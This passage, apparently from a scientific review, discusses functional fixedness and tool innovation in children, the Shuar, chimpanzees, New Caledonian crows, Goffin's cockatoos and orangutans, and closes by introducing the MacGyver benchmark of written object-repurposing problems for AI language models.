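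German and Defeyter briefly describe a larger, more convincing replication with 100 children aged 5 and 7. The experimenter named the box and pointed it out at the start so that no child would think it was off limits. Among the 7-year-olds, 89% used the box when it was empty and only 18% when it was full. The 5-year-olds did about equally well in both conditions, at 65% and 64%.

### Why 5-year-olds can escape the effect

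These results surprised psychologists because young children are usually bad at ignoring the most obvious feature of a situation. A 5-year-old should have found it especially hard to see a box full of things as anything but a container.

One possible explanation is simply that 5-year-olds don't yet firmly associate boxes with storage, so they have no usual function to look past. German and Defeyter thought this unlikely because by age 4 children can say what everyday objects are for, but they had no direct evidence about boxes. Defeyter and German addressed this by inventing objects that no child had seen before.

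They ran two experiments, each with 120 children. In both, a soft toy called Tog was stuck in the middle of a transparent tube, and only one of six objects was long and thin enough to push it out. The first experiment used familiar objects. Half of the children had a long pencil that worked and a straw that was too short. The other half had a long straw that worked and a pencil that was too short. The experimenter either wrote with the pencil and drank through the straw before presenting the problem, or laid everything out without comment.

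The second experiment used the same tube with new objects. One stick lit up a cup when placed inside it, and another made a box buzz when pushed into a hole. Children in the demonstration group learned that the sticks were for "making light" and "making music". All of them, at every age, could repeat this correctly before they saw the tube. The table shows how many children tried the right object first.

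| Age | Familiar objects, use shown | Familiar objects, use not shown | New objects, use shown | New objects, use not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% | 35% | 95% |
| 7 | 40% | 95% | 40% | 80% |

The older children had first seen the light stick only moments earlier, yet a single demonstration stopped most of them from using it as a pole. Fixedness therefore doesn't require years of habit. A difference in knowledge also can't explain why the younger children didn't show it, because everyone in the demonstration group had learned the same thing about the stick.

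Defeyter and German's explanation is that children's idea of what an object is *for* changes at around age 6. Older children and adults take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *design stance*, which means understanding an object by its designer's purpose. If they think the stick is essentially for making light, seeing it do so makes other uses harder to think of. A 5-year-old sees making light as just one thing somebody wanted to do with the stick.

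Earlier studies had suggested such a change. Researchers told people about an object that one person had made to trap bugs and another now used to collect raindrops. In Deborah Kelemen's version, 86% of adults said it was really for trapping bugs, compared with 61% of 4-year-olds. In another version, 5-year-olds chose the two uses equally often. Defeyter and German also asked children to list uses for a brick. The 7-year-olds tended to suggest things to build, such as a wall, a school or a castle, while 5-year-olds were more likely to suggest uses like propping a door open.

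Kelemen found no link between children's grasp of design and their fixedness, and Defeyter and German accept that this can count as a failure to replicate their earlier result. "Immunity" is too strong a word for some of the data. With the pencil and the straw, the demonstration lowered the 5-year-olds' first choices from 80% to 60%. That drop is not significant with 20 children in each group, but it is hardly evidence of no effect. The result for first choices was clearer with the new objects, but the time children took to select the right stick after a demonstration did not differ reliably with age.

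Some older children may also have seen that the light stick would fit the tube but felt that they shouldn't poke a toy with it. That would be a matter of propensity rather than capability. The experimenter told the children they could use any of the puppet's things, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Does inventiveness grow with age?

Older children seem more inventive in the hook task, but in the box task the effect of age depended on where the objects were placed. When the objects lay beside the box, the average solution time fell from 56 seconds at age 5 to 29 seconds at age 7. When they were inside it, the average rose from 45 to 115 seconds over the same ages. Older children were better at the problem itself but more easily misled by seeing the box used as a container.

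Lew-Levy, Milks and colleagues (2020), in *Where innovations flourish*, write that 5-year-olds outperform older children and adults in tasks that require considering objects' uses or causal relationships in innovative ways. Defeyter and German's results only partly support this, because they tested no adults and the 5-year-olds had an advantage only after a demonstration. With the new objects and no demonstration, the 5-year-olds were slower than the older children to select the right stick.

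The tasks also differ in what the child has to do, since Bobo's box is already on the table but the hook has to be made. A loose idea of what things are for probably helps a child choose among objects in view, but the child still has to work out the shape of a hook and how to make one.

Failing the hook task doesn't always mean that a child lacks the idea of using a hook. Lew-Levy and colleagues mention a Bondongo child who responded to the task by asking to go and get his fishing hook. He had clearly thought of a hook, but fetching one he already owned doesn't count as success on the task.

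### Fixedness where specialised tools are few

Tim German and Clark Barrett tested whether people become fixed on designed functions because they live among objects that do one job, such as corkscrews and staple guns. They studied the Shuar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar own relatively few specialised artefacts, and they use a machete for many ordinary tasks. *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* (2005) reports that the Shuar participants still showed fixedness.

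The 29 participants were aged 12 to 25, with a mean of about 16. They first solved a version of the box problem, then had to bridge a toy river with a spoon that either stood in a cup of rice or lay beside it. People who saw the spoon in the rice took longer to pick it up and to finish the bridge. In the box problem, participants were somewhat slower to choose the box when it had held the other objects, but no slower to complete the tower. The statistical tests were one-tailed, but the difference in time to choose the box still just missed significance.

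This is decent evidence that people can develop functional fixedness without growing up among single-purpose gadgets, but weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that design may be central to how people everywhere think about artefacts. Nobody from an industrial society took the same two tests, so the study can't show whether the Shuar are less fixed than other people. It also included no young children, whose results might have shown whether fixedness appears at the same age as in industrial societies.

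### Chimpanzees with a hose

Ebel and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees, like people, come to see a tool as having a particular function, which many researchers had doubted. The tool was a piece of hose, which an ape can drink through because it is hollow and poke with because it is fairly stiff.

The 16 chimpanzees lived at Leipzig Zoo. Ebel and colleagues paired them by sex, age and general motivation, and randomly split the pairs between two groups of eight. The experience group drank juice through the hose in five sessions on separate days. The control group had two five-minute sessions with the hose and an empty container. They could handle the hose as they liked, but did not learn that it could be used for drinking.

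All the chimpanzees then faced a horizontal tube with a banana pellet inside. Barriers near the ends kept out a straight stick, and a piece of string was too limp to push anything, so they needed the hose. The hose stood in the empty drinking container, with the stick and the string in front. There were three sessions of up to five minutes each, two soon after the drinking or exploring phase and a third about nine months later.

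All eight control chimpanzees solved the problem, compared with five of the eight that had drunk juice through the hose. The experienced chimpanzees took longer to get the pellet (p = .007) and longer to pull the hose out of the container (p = .004). They touched the hose as soon as the control chimpanzees did, so they hadn't overlooked it. Six of them sucked on the dry hose, compared with only one control chimpanzee. They seem to have remembered the juice and then turned to the stick and the string when they got none.

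This looks much like functional fixedness in people, but there may be a simpler explanation. The chimpanzees may have had a habit of sucking on the hose that interfered with poking with it, without any notion of what the hose was for. Ebel and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that such conflicts between actions may contribute to fixedness in people too. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether apes think of tools in terms of function.

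The groups also differed in more than one way. The control chimpanzees had ten minutes of free play with a hose that gave no juice, and may have learned more about how it bends. A better-matched control group would have had the same free play and drunk juice just as often through something else.

The difference between the groups looked similar after nine months, and Ebel and colleagues conclude that the fixation had lasted, a striking result after only five drinking sessions. But all the chimpanzees had already tried the tube twice by then, so they could have remembered the solution or repeated their earlier failed attempts. To test how long the drinking experience itself has an effect, researchers would need to wait nine months after the drinking sessions before showing the chimpanzees the tube for the first time.

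With eight chimpanzees in each group, only a large difference in success rates could be statistically significant. All eight control chimpanzees succeeded, so at least five of the experienced ones would have had to fail for the difference to be significant, and three did. The delay was detectable because times carry more information than pass-or-fail results. The study therefore supports the claim that using the hose for drinking slowed these chimpanzees down. It can't show that this experience had no effect on whether they eventually succeeded, and it gives only a rough idea of how large the effect would be in other chimpanzees.

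### Watching another chimpanzee drink

In the second study, Ebel and colleagues asked whether a chimpanzee could become fixed on a tool's function without using the tool. Fourteen chimpanzees took part, 13 of them from the first study. The researchers evenly divided the chimpanzees that had drunk through the hose between the two new groups.

Seven chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee drink juice through a blue straw six times over three days. The other seven watched her handle the same straw with no juice present. All fourteen observers then had two five-minute sessions with a U-shaped tube containing a banana pellet. The straw stood in an empty drinking container, again with a stick and a string nearby.

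The tube task was too hard for nearly every subject. The straw was slightly curved, and a chimpanzee had to turn it the right way to get it around the bend in the tube. Only two chimpanzees, both from the control group, touched the pellet with the straw, and only one of them pushed the pellet out.

Success could no longer distinguish the groups, so the researchers counted how often chimpanzees put the straw into the tube at all. Those that had watched the drinking did so less often (p = .022). But they did not show the clearest sign of fixedness from the first study, a delay in pulling the straw out of the container.

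Ebel and colleagues call the result tentative because they chose the new measure after seeing that the planned one had failed. Another complication is that the observers were drinking too while they watched, since the researchers kept them in place by giving them diluted juice through a thin hose. The first study gives fair evidence that a chimpanzee's own experience can cause fixedness, and the second gives a reason to repeat the observation experiment with an easier tube.

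Comparative psychologists often have this problem because they have too few apes to set some aside for testing how hard a task is. Ebel and colleagues had already abandoned two preliminary experiments with other tools, a brush with a pointed end and an L-shaped tool, because too few apes solved them.

### The floating peanut

More than a decade earlier, another experiment at the same zoo had suggested fixedness in chimpanzees, although it was designed to test something else. Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, fixed a narrow transparent tube upright on a wall, with a peanut out of reach at the bottom. The room had no sticks, but it had a water dispenser up to a metre away. An ape could get the peanut by filling its mouth at the dispenser and spitting into the tube until the peanut floated up. In an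 earlier study, five orangutans in Leipzig had all done this on their first trial.

The Leipzig chimpanzees did far worse. None of the 19 chimpanzees or five gorillas put any water into the tube in eight trials of up to 20 minutes each. Some of them collected water and spat it at the experimenter.

At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, 9 of 25 chimpanzees spat into the tube, and 5 of those 9 (20% of the group) got the peanut. They evidently weren't just spitting in frustration, because in later tests successful chimpanzees, including six that had learned from demonstrations, seldom spat into the tube when the peanut was glued near its top or lay on a platform outside it.

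The difference between the two groups might have come from the dispensers. The one in Leipzig had been in the testing room since the room was built, and the chimpanzees were used to drinking from it, while the one on Ngamba was a few days old. The researchers began to suspect the dispenser while training a Leipzig chimpanzee called Frodo to demonstrate the solution. Frodo would take water for the tube from a bottle, a hose, a small bowl or a new dispenser, but never from the old one, even when people knocked on it and pointed to it.

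Hanus and colleagues then installed a new dispenser beside the old one and tested 19 Leipzig chimpanzees, of which 16 had failed the original test and three had never taken it. Five chimpanzees spat water into the tube, always taking it from the new dispenser, and two got the peanut. One of those two was new to the test, so only one of the 16 that had failed before succeeded.

The choice of dispenser is the most persuasive part of this evidence, since the old one still worked. But a new object may attract attention because it is new, and for seven of the chimpanzees it was also about 60 cm closer to the tube. Hanus and colleagues did not give a separate group extra trials with only the old dispenser, which would have shown whether more time was enough. Four of the 16 chimpanzees that had failed earlier now spat into the tube. If chance were the only influence, all four changes would go in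 the same direction one time in eight.

The orangutans don't fit the explanation either. Those in Leipzig had solved the problem in the same facility with the same set-up, while none of the ten at an Indonesian sanctuary solved it with a water source that was new to them. Hanus and colleagues call their evidence for fixedness suggestive, which seems right. The hose study makes fixedness more believable, but it was done at the same research centre, so it doesn't show that chimpanzees elsewhere behave the same way.

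### Children with the same tube

Hanus and colleagues also gave the tube to 72 children in Leipzig, with a pitcher of water in place of the dispenser. Each child had one trial of up to eight minutes. Two of 24 children aged 4 (8%), 10 of 24 aged 6 (42%) and 14 of 24 aged 8 (58%) retrieved the peanut. Seeing the peanut already floating in a little water helped. Among the 8-year-olds, 9 of 12 succeeded when the tube held some water and 5 of 12 when it was dry. No 4-year-old succeeded with a dry tube.

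The chimpanzees and orangutans in this study and the earlier one, taken together, did better than the 4-year-olds and worse than the older children. Hanus and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to the apes. Every child who thought of using the water got the peanut by tipping the pitcher. A chimpanzee on Ngamba needed between 2 and 12 mouthfuls, and had to aim them into a narrow opening without swallowing the water. Several apes thought of using the water but gave up before they got the peanut.

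Just before the test, the experimenter had also asked the children to water some plants with the pitcher, to make it clear that they were allowed to use it. Hanus and colleagues considered whether this might have led the children to see the pitcher only as a watering can, and decided that doing it once was too little to matter. Yet one demonstration of the light stick had been enough to deter most of Defeyter and German's 6- and 7-year-olds from using it for something else. But watering the plants might also have helped, by giving the children practice at pouring. A second group that went straight to the tube would have shown which effect was larger.

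## Hook-bending experiments with birds and apes, and the animals' earlier experience

Hanus and colleagues knew when the children had last used the pitcher, because watering the plants was part of the experiment. Researchers usually know far less about an animal's past. Betty, the New Caledonian crow whose wire hook inspired the children's hook task, lived in the wild until her capture as a juvenile in March 2000. More than a decade after she became famous for bending wire, biologists learned that wild crows of her species bend their tools too.

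### Betty's wire

In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) put a small bucket of meat at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive crows a choice between a hooked wire and a straight one. The experiment was not designed to test whether crows could make hooks. On the fifth trial, however, the male took the hooked wire away, and the other crow, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

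The researchers then ran new trials in which they laid one straight piece of garden wire, 9 cm long, on top of the tube. They called a trial valid if either bird got the food, and invalid if a bird dropped the wire into the tube and couldn't get it back. Ten trials were valid and seven were invalid. Betty bent the wire and used it to get the food in nine of the valid trials, and the male got the food with a straight wire in the other one.

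Betty made a hook and got the food with it in 9 of 17 trials. In at least one of the others, she bent the wire and then dropped it. Describing this as a 90% success rate would be misleading, because every valid trial ended with food by definition.

To make a hook, Betty wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape on the apparatus, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. On average, she started bending the wire 35 seconds into the trial and was using the hook 6 seconds later. In all but one case, she tried the straight wire first.

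Weir and colleagues had good reasons to see this as innovation. As far as they knew, Betty's only experience with pliable material was an hour of playing with pipe cleaners a year earlier. She had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone bend one. Biologists knew that wild New Caledonian crows made hooks, but only by detaching forked twigs and trimming them. Betty bent wire instead, a method the researchers thought would probably not work on natural materials. They added that her behaviour probably drew on earlier experience with objects of some kind.

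### What wild crows do

The belief about natural materials turned out to be wrong. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked stick tools to get food out of holes in logs. Ten of the crows bent the shafts of some or all of their tools, usually after they had worked on the hook. The researchers later saw wild crows do the same. Most birds held the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One bird wedged sticks upright in holes and pulled them sideways, much as Betty had done with her wire.

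The crows make the hook on these tools by carving the joint where the twig met the main stem, not by bending. They then bend the shaft to curve it slightly, which may bring the hook into the middle of the bird's view. The shrub they prefer in this area has springy stems, so a crow has to bend a stem well past its final shape. Garden wire springs back much less, so a crow that treated wire like a stem would put a pronounced bend in it and might make a hook without intending to.

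This finding removes the main reason to think that Betty invented the bending action. It also makes her speed less impressive, since an animal can quickly carry out a routine it already has. But it doesn't show that she bent the wire out of habit. Eight of the 18 crows were never seen bending a tool, and Weir and colleagues had never seen Betty do anything similar with other objects. Even if she had the routine, she still had to apply it to an unfamiliar metal in a situation where it helped. Rutz and colleagues acknowledge that she may have understood something about what the task required.

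In *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, a review of how tool use originates, Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) argue that Betty was innovative either way, because she used an old routine on a new material for a new purpose. They say that wild crows bend the tool's handle, whereas she needed a hook. That contrast seems slightly overstated, because Rutz and colleagues describe crows curving the working end of the shaft.

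Rutz and colleagues point out that the original experiment lacked a simple control, a task in which Betty had wire but did not need to bend it. If she had bent it anyway, habit would have been the better explanation. In other experiments she used sticks, bamboo skewers and thin dowelling, and nobody reported her trying to bend them. But these materials hardly bend, so those experiments are a poor substitute for a test with wire.

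A later study came closer to providing the missing control. Weir and Kacelnik (2006), in *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, gave Betty strips of aluminium that she had to bend in some tasks and straighten in others. She changed the strip appropriately on four of the five trials that required straightening, where simply bending it would have made things worse. However, on one filmed trial she probed for the food seven times before changing the strip's shape, according to notes that the University of Oxford published with the films.

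Wild crows also adjust the shafts of their tools while foraging, so some flexibility may be part of their routine. The result also comes from one bird that had five chances to straighten a strip. Still, of Betty's results, this one is the hardest to explain as a fixed habit.

### Cockatoos

Rutz and colleagues suggest that rooks provide better evidence than Betty, because nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food. Four captive rooks that had already used ready-made hooks all bent wire into hooks, three of them on the first trial. But rooks build nests out of twigs, which they may bend as they build.

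Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017), in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, chose Goffin's cockatoos partly because they nest in existing tree holes and don't weave or bend anything to make a nest. The researchers had also made more than 1,800 individual field recordings without seeing a wild bird use a tool. That part of the argument has since weakened, as the argument about Betty did. According to Colbourne and Auersperg, some individual Goffin's cockatoos in the wild make and use sets of tools, although neither paper describes them bending anything.

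The 13 cockatoos in the experiment had grown up in captivity. All had made straight stick tools, but none had used a hook or handled pliable material. The bending task was much like the children's hook task, and the unbending task was like the children's task of straightening a folded pipe cleaner. Each bird had up to 15 minutes per trial to get a piece of cashew.

Every bird first tried both tasks without help. About half of them, the experience group, then got a ready-made hook beside the tube and, later, one already inside the tube and caught on the bucket's handle. After practising with these hooks, they tried the original problem again. The control group kept getting the original problem.

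No bird solved either task on its first trial. Three eventually made working hooks: Fini and Figaro from the experience group, and Moneypenny from the control group. Four birds straightened the pipe cleaner and got the nut. Three of them were from the experience group, and the one from the control group succeeded only once. Two birds became consistently successful at each task, and only Fini did so at both.

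Moneypenny is the most interesting case because she had never used a hook, or even seen a ready-made one. She first succeeded in her ninth session and did so consistently from the sixteenth. She got the idea of a hook without help, but she and the other birds had watched a person wrap the pipe cleaner around a pen to show them that it keeps its shape when bent.

It is less clear how Moneypenny got the idea. A session ended when a bird failed a trial, so her eight failures gave her up to two hours with the materials, and in seven of those sessions she bent the wire into something like a hook. She may have produced a useful shape by accident and then repeated it. Laumer and colleagues doubt that random handling followed by reward could have been enough. The bird has to bend only the tip, turn the wire around, insert it, catch the handle and keep pulling, and only the last step earns food. They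 acknowledge that she may at first have bent the wire out of frustration.

Her later behaviour was more orderly. In 74% of her successful trials, she turned the tool around and used the hooked end immediately after making it. This is good evidence that she had learned which end to use, but we can learn little from it about how she made her first successful hook.

The study was also too small to show how much the stepwise help contributed. Two of the seven birds in the experience group made hooks, as did one of the six control birds. Fini began handling the wire much more after using the hook already in the tube, so the help may well have mattered for her. In the unbending task, the birds mostly straightened the wire by forcing it into the tube, much as some children did with a folded pipe cleaner. Seeing a straight wire work may simply have encouraged them to push stiff things into the tube.

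### Orangutans

In *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018) gave similar tasks to five adult orangutans at Leipzig Zoo, using aluminium wire instead of the pipe cleaner. Two made a hook and got the food on their first trial, Pini in 1 minute 44 seconds and Padana in 5 minutes 15 seconds. Four of the five straightened a folded wire on their first trial. Three did so within a minute, and the fourth, Raja, needed more than nine minutes.

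| | New Caledonian crows | Goffin's cockatoos | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 2 | 13 | 5 adults |
| Made a hook that worked | 1 | 3 | 2 unaided, 1 after help |
| First success | Fifth trial of the choice experiment | Ninth and tenth trials, for the two consistent birds | First trial, for the two consistent animals |
| Straightened the material and got the food | Only Betty tested | 4 | 4 unaided, 1 after help |

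A 6-year-old called Tanah also took part because the keepers could not separate her from her mother. She made a working hook in 6 of 20 trials but never got faster, and usually left the wire unmodified for several minutes.

Earlier experience with hooks doesn't explain who succeeded. Ten years earlier, Pini and an orangutan called Dokana had both used a rigid metal hook to pull in a bottle of juice, yet Dokana failed the bending task. Padana succeeded without that experience.

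The researchers offered stepwise help to animals that had not used the metal hook, but only after they failed. In the bending task, they offered it to Raja and a male called Bimbo. Raja later made a working hook in 2 of 8 trials, and Bimbo never did. This procedure can show whether help lets a failing animal succeed. But the most capable animals never receive the help, so the results can't show how much hook experience would benefit orangutans in general.

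The orangutans, too, had some experience with bending. Each had two 15-minute sessions to play with the wire and string, and had watched a person wrap them around a pen. Orangutans also build nests every night by bending and weaving branches. Laumer and colleagues argue that nest building involves different movements from holding a wire in one hand and bending its tip with the teeth. This is a fair response to the idea that the animals repeated a fixed movement, but they may still have had a general tendency to bend long, thin things.

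### Signs of goal-directed tool-making

In these studies, researchers looked for several signs that an animal was working towards a goal rather than just trying things until something worked.

**Speed of the first success** matters because blind trial and error should take a while. Pini and Padana succeeded quickly, although a single trial can contain several attempts. Pini changed the wire five times before she got the food, and Padana changed hers three times. Speeds are harder to compare between species because orangutans can use their hands and teeth together, whereas a cockatoo's curved beak is badly suited to holding wire. Papers also differ in their counts for the same bird. Laumer and colleagues write that Betty first succeeded on her second trial, while the original report places her first hook on the fifth trial of the choice experiment.

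If an animal modifies the material before inserting it, this suggests that it expects the unmodified material to fail. Pini bent the tip of the wire three seconds after first picking it up. Betty and Padana probed with the straight wire before they bent it, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't expect it to fail, since trying it takes very little effort. The order is most informative on the first trial, because an animal that has already been rewarded for bending a wire and then inserting it may simply repeat the sequence.

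Repeated success is less likely to be a lucky accident. The two successful orangutans made working hooks in trial after trial, whereas the control cockatoo that straightened the pipe cleaner once never did it again. But repetition mainly shows that the animal learned from its first success, which could have been either accidental or planned.

**Reversal** means changing the material in the opposite way when the task requires it. An animal that has only learned to bend wire should do badly when it needs to straighten a folded one. Pini and Padana did the bending task first. When they were given the folded wire, both straightened it and got the food in under 30 seconds. This is some of the best evidence in these studies, because neither had yet earned food by straightening wire.

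The other three adults did the straightening task first, and none of them became reliable hook makers. Laumer and colleagues conclude that practice at straightening had no influence on bending, but that is hard to know with only five animals. If the order made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two consistent hook makers were the two that started with bending. Having just learned that a straight wire gets food might have made it harder for the other three to think of a hook, as drinking through the hose seems to have distracted Ebel and colleagues' chimpanzees from poking with it.

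The researchers also tested whether Pini and Padana could adjust the shape of the hook. They attached the bucket to the bottom of the tube with Velcro, so that a shallow hook would slip off the handle. Both orangutans made sharper hooks than before. The average angle of Padana's hooks fell from 111° to 86°, and that of Pini's fell from 137° to 69° (a straight wire is 180°).

The angle of Pini's hooks changed suddenly, which her overall average doesn't show. Her hooks averaged about 111° for roughly the first seven trials and about 47° after that, when she also got the food much faster. Laumer and colleagues think she probably learned the better angle by trial and error. The orangutan bent a wire within seconds of picking it up but apparently needed several trials to learn how sharply to bend it, so a single label such as "insight" would describe her badly.

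An inherited routine, like trial and error, could explain hook-bending without planning. It could produce a fast first success, the right order of steps and reliable repetition together. Reversal and adjustment are better evidence against a rigid routine, because they require the animal to change what it does when the problem changes.

### Giving naive animals the materials

Researchers use a *latent-solution test* to find out whether animals can produce a behaviour without having seen it. They choose a behaviour known from the wild, find animals that have never seen it, and give them the materials and a reason to use them. If an animal then produces the behaviour, it can't have copied it.

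The test comes from a dispute about ape culture. Chimpanzee communities use different tools, and many researchers think the animals learn their techniques by copying each other. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, argue that each ape works out the technique for itself. On their account, other apes mainly affect how likely it is to do so, for example by drawing its attention to a stone next to a nut. The "zone of latent solutions" is everything a species can come up with in this way.

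Bandini and Tennie (2017), in *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, tested a behaviour from Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees collect floating algae by putting a stick into the water and gently swivelling the wrist. The researchers were interested in the scooping movement and already knew that chimpanzees in many places pick up and modify sticks, so it didn't matter that the animals in their study had handled sticks before.

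The 14 chimpanzees lived in two separate groups at a British zoo. To check that the chimpanzees were naive, the researchers interviewed all the keepers separately about the animals' tool use, earlier experiments and enrichment activities. The keepers agreed that the chimpanzees had never had to retrieve out-of-reach food and had never used the swivelling movement. The enclosure had no open water.

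The researchers then placed a container of water outside the mesh, with three pieces of hard bread floating in it, and left bamboo sticks inside the enclosure. Each group had three ten-minute sessions. One female in each group scooped up the bread in the first session, HO after 6 minutes 23 seconds and LO after 7 minutes 9 seconds. Both used the swivelling movement. They also pressed the bread against the side of the container and slid it up over the rim, a technique that would not work in a pond.

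Only 2 of the 14 animals scooped, but others may have been able to. HO and LO took over the apparatus and kept the others away. The others had also seen scooping by then, so a later success would not have counted as independent invention. In a group test like this, only the first animal to show a behaviour provides clear evidence of inventing it.

Bandini and Tennie propose two standards of proof. For a complex behaviour such as cracking nuts with a hammer and anvil, they accept evidence from a single naive animal, because nobody would expect the behaviour to happen by chance. For a simpler one such as scooping, they require two animals that could not have influenced each other. Requiring two animals is a convention, but chance is an unlikely explanation here because HO scooped in 20 of her attempts and LO in 55.

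A bigger limitation is that the set-up encouraged scooping. The researchers cut the bread into half-moons so that a chimpanzee could lift it by scooping, and they modelled the sticks on ones that wild chimpanzees had used. This is reasonable for testing whether chimpanzees can come up with the movement. But when animals face nearly the same problem with nearly the same materials, some similarity in their solutions is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how much each animal had to work out.

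### How naive the animals must be

Interviews with keepers can cover only what the keepers saw and remember. Three of the 14 chimpanzees were not born in captivity, and nobody could describe their early lives in detail. But HO and LO were both born at the zoo, so either could have copied scooping only if another chimpanzee had shown it to them without any keeper noticing.

Bandini, Reeves and colleagues (2021) report in *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* that the critics Miriam Haidle and Oliver Schlaudt object that the approach requires completely naive individuals, which do not exist because every ape grows up among others and learns from its surroundings. Bandini and colleagues reply that the animals may have a normal social life and plenty of experience with objects, as long as they have had no chance to copy the particular behaviour.

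This reply is adequate if the question is only whether copying is necessary, because a chimpanzee can play with sticks for 30 years without seeing anyone scoop. The critics' point matters more if someone uses the same result as evidence that the chimpanzee invented scooping from scratch, because those 30 years of play may have supplied most of the solution. Similarly, an AI model's training data can supply most of an answer without containing the full answer.

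Rearing history can distort the results in either direction. Bandini and Tennie (2020) reviewed reports of spontaneous tool use in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*. They excluded animals with extensive human training or contact, which may gain abilities that others of their species lack. They also excluded animals when there was strong evidence of deprived living conditions, which may prevent normal behaviour from developing. For the remaining cases, they mostly had to rely on the original researchers' word that the animals were naive.

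They suggest that a captive animal counts as free of unusual human influence if it lives with its own species, has had no intensive training and grew up with its mother. The scooping study does not fully meet this standard, because people had raised LO by hand. Hand-rearing makes her a less typical chimpanzee, although it doesn't teach scooping. Without her, the study would have only one of the two animals it required.

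Ordinary captivity also affects tool use. Captive apes have more free time and often use tools more than wild ones. Colbourne and Auersperg note that captive bonobos' tool use is as varied and complex as that of captive chimpanzees, although wild bonobos use far fewer tools than wild chimpanzees. Bandini and Tennie argue that captivity makes tool use more likely but doesn't determine its form. That seems right for scooping, but it means that success in a zoo is a poor guide to how often wild animals would invent the same behavior.

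### What a success establishes

One naive animal's success can refute the claim that the behaviour requires copying, but wild animals may still copy it. A person who could work out how to tie a simple knot alone may have learned it from a parent.

One animal's success also doesn't show that every member of its species could do the same. Alex Thornton and Dieter Lukas raised this objection about "genius" performances by single animals. Tennie and colleagues reply that apes differ from each other little enough that a hint from another ape can make up the difference.

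Their example is a floating-peanut experiment in which some chimpanzees saw a demonstrator spit water into the tube and others saw someone pour water in from a bottle. The two groups then spat at similar rates, so they did not need to see the spitting itself. But both groups had seen that adding water helps, which is a large part of the solution. Without a demonstration, most of Hanus and colleagues' chimpanzees never got the peanut, so individuals appear to differ more when nobody has given them that hint.

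Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Captive New Caledonian crows that were skilled with sticks did not make stepped tools when researchers gave them the leaves that some wild crows use to make them. They may need to learn the technique from others, or they may have lacked time, motivation or a reason to prefer the new tool. Researchers also disagree about how much nut-cracking by chimpanzees depends on learning from others. Tennie and colleagues count it as a latent solution because a few captive groups seem to have invented it without a model. Colbourne and Auersperg describe it as hard to invent and heavily dependent on social learning. Both descriptions could be true if invention is possible but very rare.

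Even when an animal clearly succeeds, researchers learn little about how it found the solution. Tennie and colleagues define the zone of latent solutions broadly enough to include everything from yawning to complex reasoning, as long as the animal didn't need to copy the behavior's form. New Caledonian crows that grow up without a tool-using adult still develop basic stick tool use, so they would pass a latent-solution test for it, probably because of an inherited disposition. If Betty's bending came from a similar disposition, it was a latent solution too. The test only rules out copying, so researchers still need tasks like the folded wire and the Velcro bucket to find out what kind of individual ability is responsible.

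### Flexible and stereotyped tool use

Researchers have traditionally divided tool use into *stereotyped* and *flexible* kinds. Stereotyped tool use appears throughout a species, develops without social contact, varies little between individuals and occurs only in particular contexts. The standard example is a digger wasp that pounds its burrow closed with a stone. Flexible tool use changes with the situation and differs between individuals or groups, as when chimpanzees use a set of tools to open a termite mound and fish for the termites inside.

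Colbourne and Auersperg think this division has held the field back because many species fall in between. Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos inherit a tendency to use sticks, but five young finches in one experiment developed an upward levering movement that would have been useless in the wild. New Caledonian crows also inherit basic stick use, and they choose tools by length and diameter and save good ones for later. Animals that inherit basic tool use can therefore still use tools flexibly, which is another reason to doubt that the discovery about wild crows fully explains Betty's behaviour.

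In some other species, an inherited habit makes certain inventions more likely, but not every animal goes on to use tools. Long-tailed macaques tend to pound food against hard surfaces, and much of their tool use involves pounding with stones. Macaques in Bali that often banged stones together in play were more likely to solve a puzzle box that required pounding. Goffin's cockatoos have no obvious habit of this kind, and each bird has its own way of holding a stick.

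Colbourne and Auersperg propose that all these species are motivated to combine objects for its own sake. When researchers gave parrots and crows a set of toys with no food reward, the Goffin's cockatoos inserted objects into holes and stacked rings on poles. The young New Caledonian crows mostly inserted objects and never stacked rings, which fits a species that probes for food with sticks.

This evidence is mostly correlational, and an animal might combine objects more often because it is already skilled with tools. The cockatoo results are less open to that objection, because the researchers recorded the birds' play before tool use appeared in the same captive group.

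## Written and illustrated repurposing problems given to AI models

In most tests of tool repurposing for AI, a language model reads about a problem or looks at pictures of it, then names the object it would use. Nobody tries the idea out, whereas a cockatoo that wants a nut out of a tube has to bend the wire itself. The model's score therefore depends on how the researchers decide which ideas would work.

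### MacGyver

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 problems, each of which describes an everyday difficulty and lists the objects available. In one, the solver has to use a wine bottle as a rolling pin. GPT-4 drafted the problems, then made them harder by adding objects that were unlikely to help and details that ruled out an earlier solution. Three human judges checked each problem. The judges classified 1,306 problems as solvable, and 1,073 of those as requiring an unconventional use of some object. For the 377 unsolvable problems, the correct response was to explain why nothing would work.

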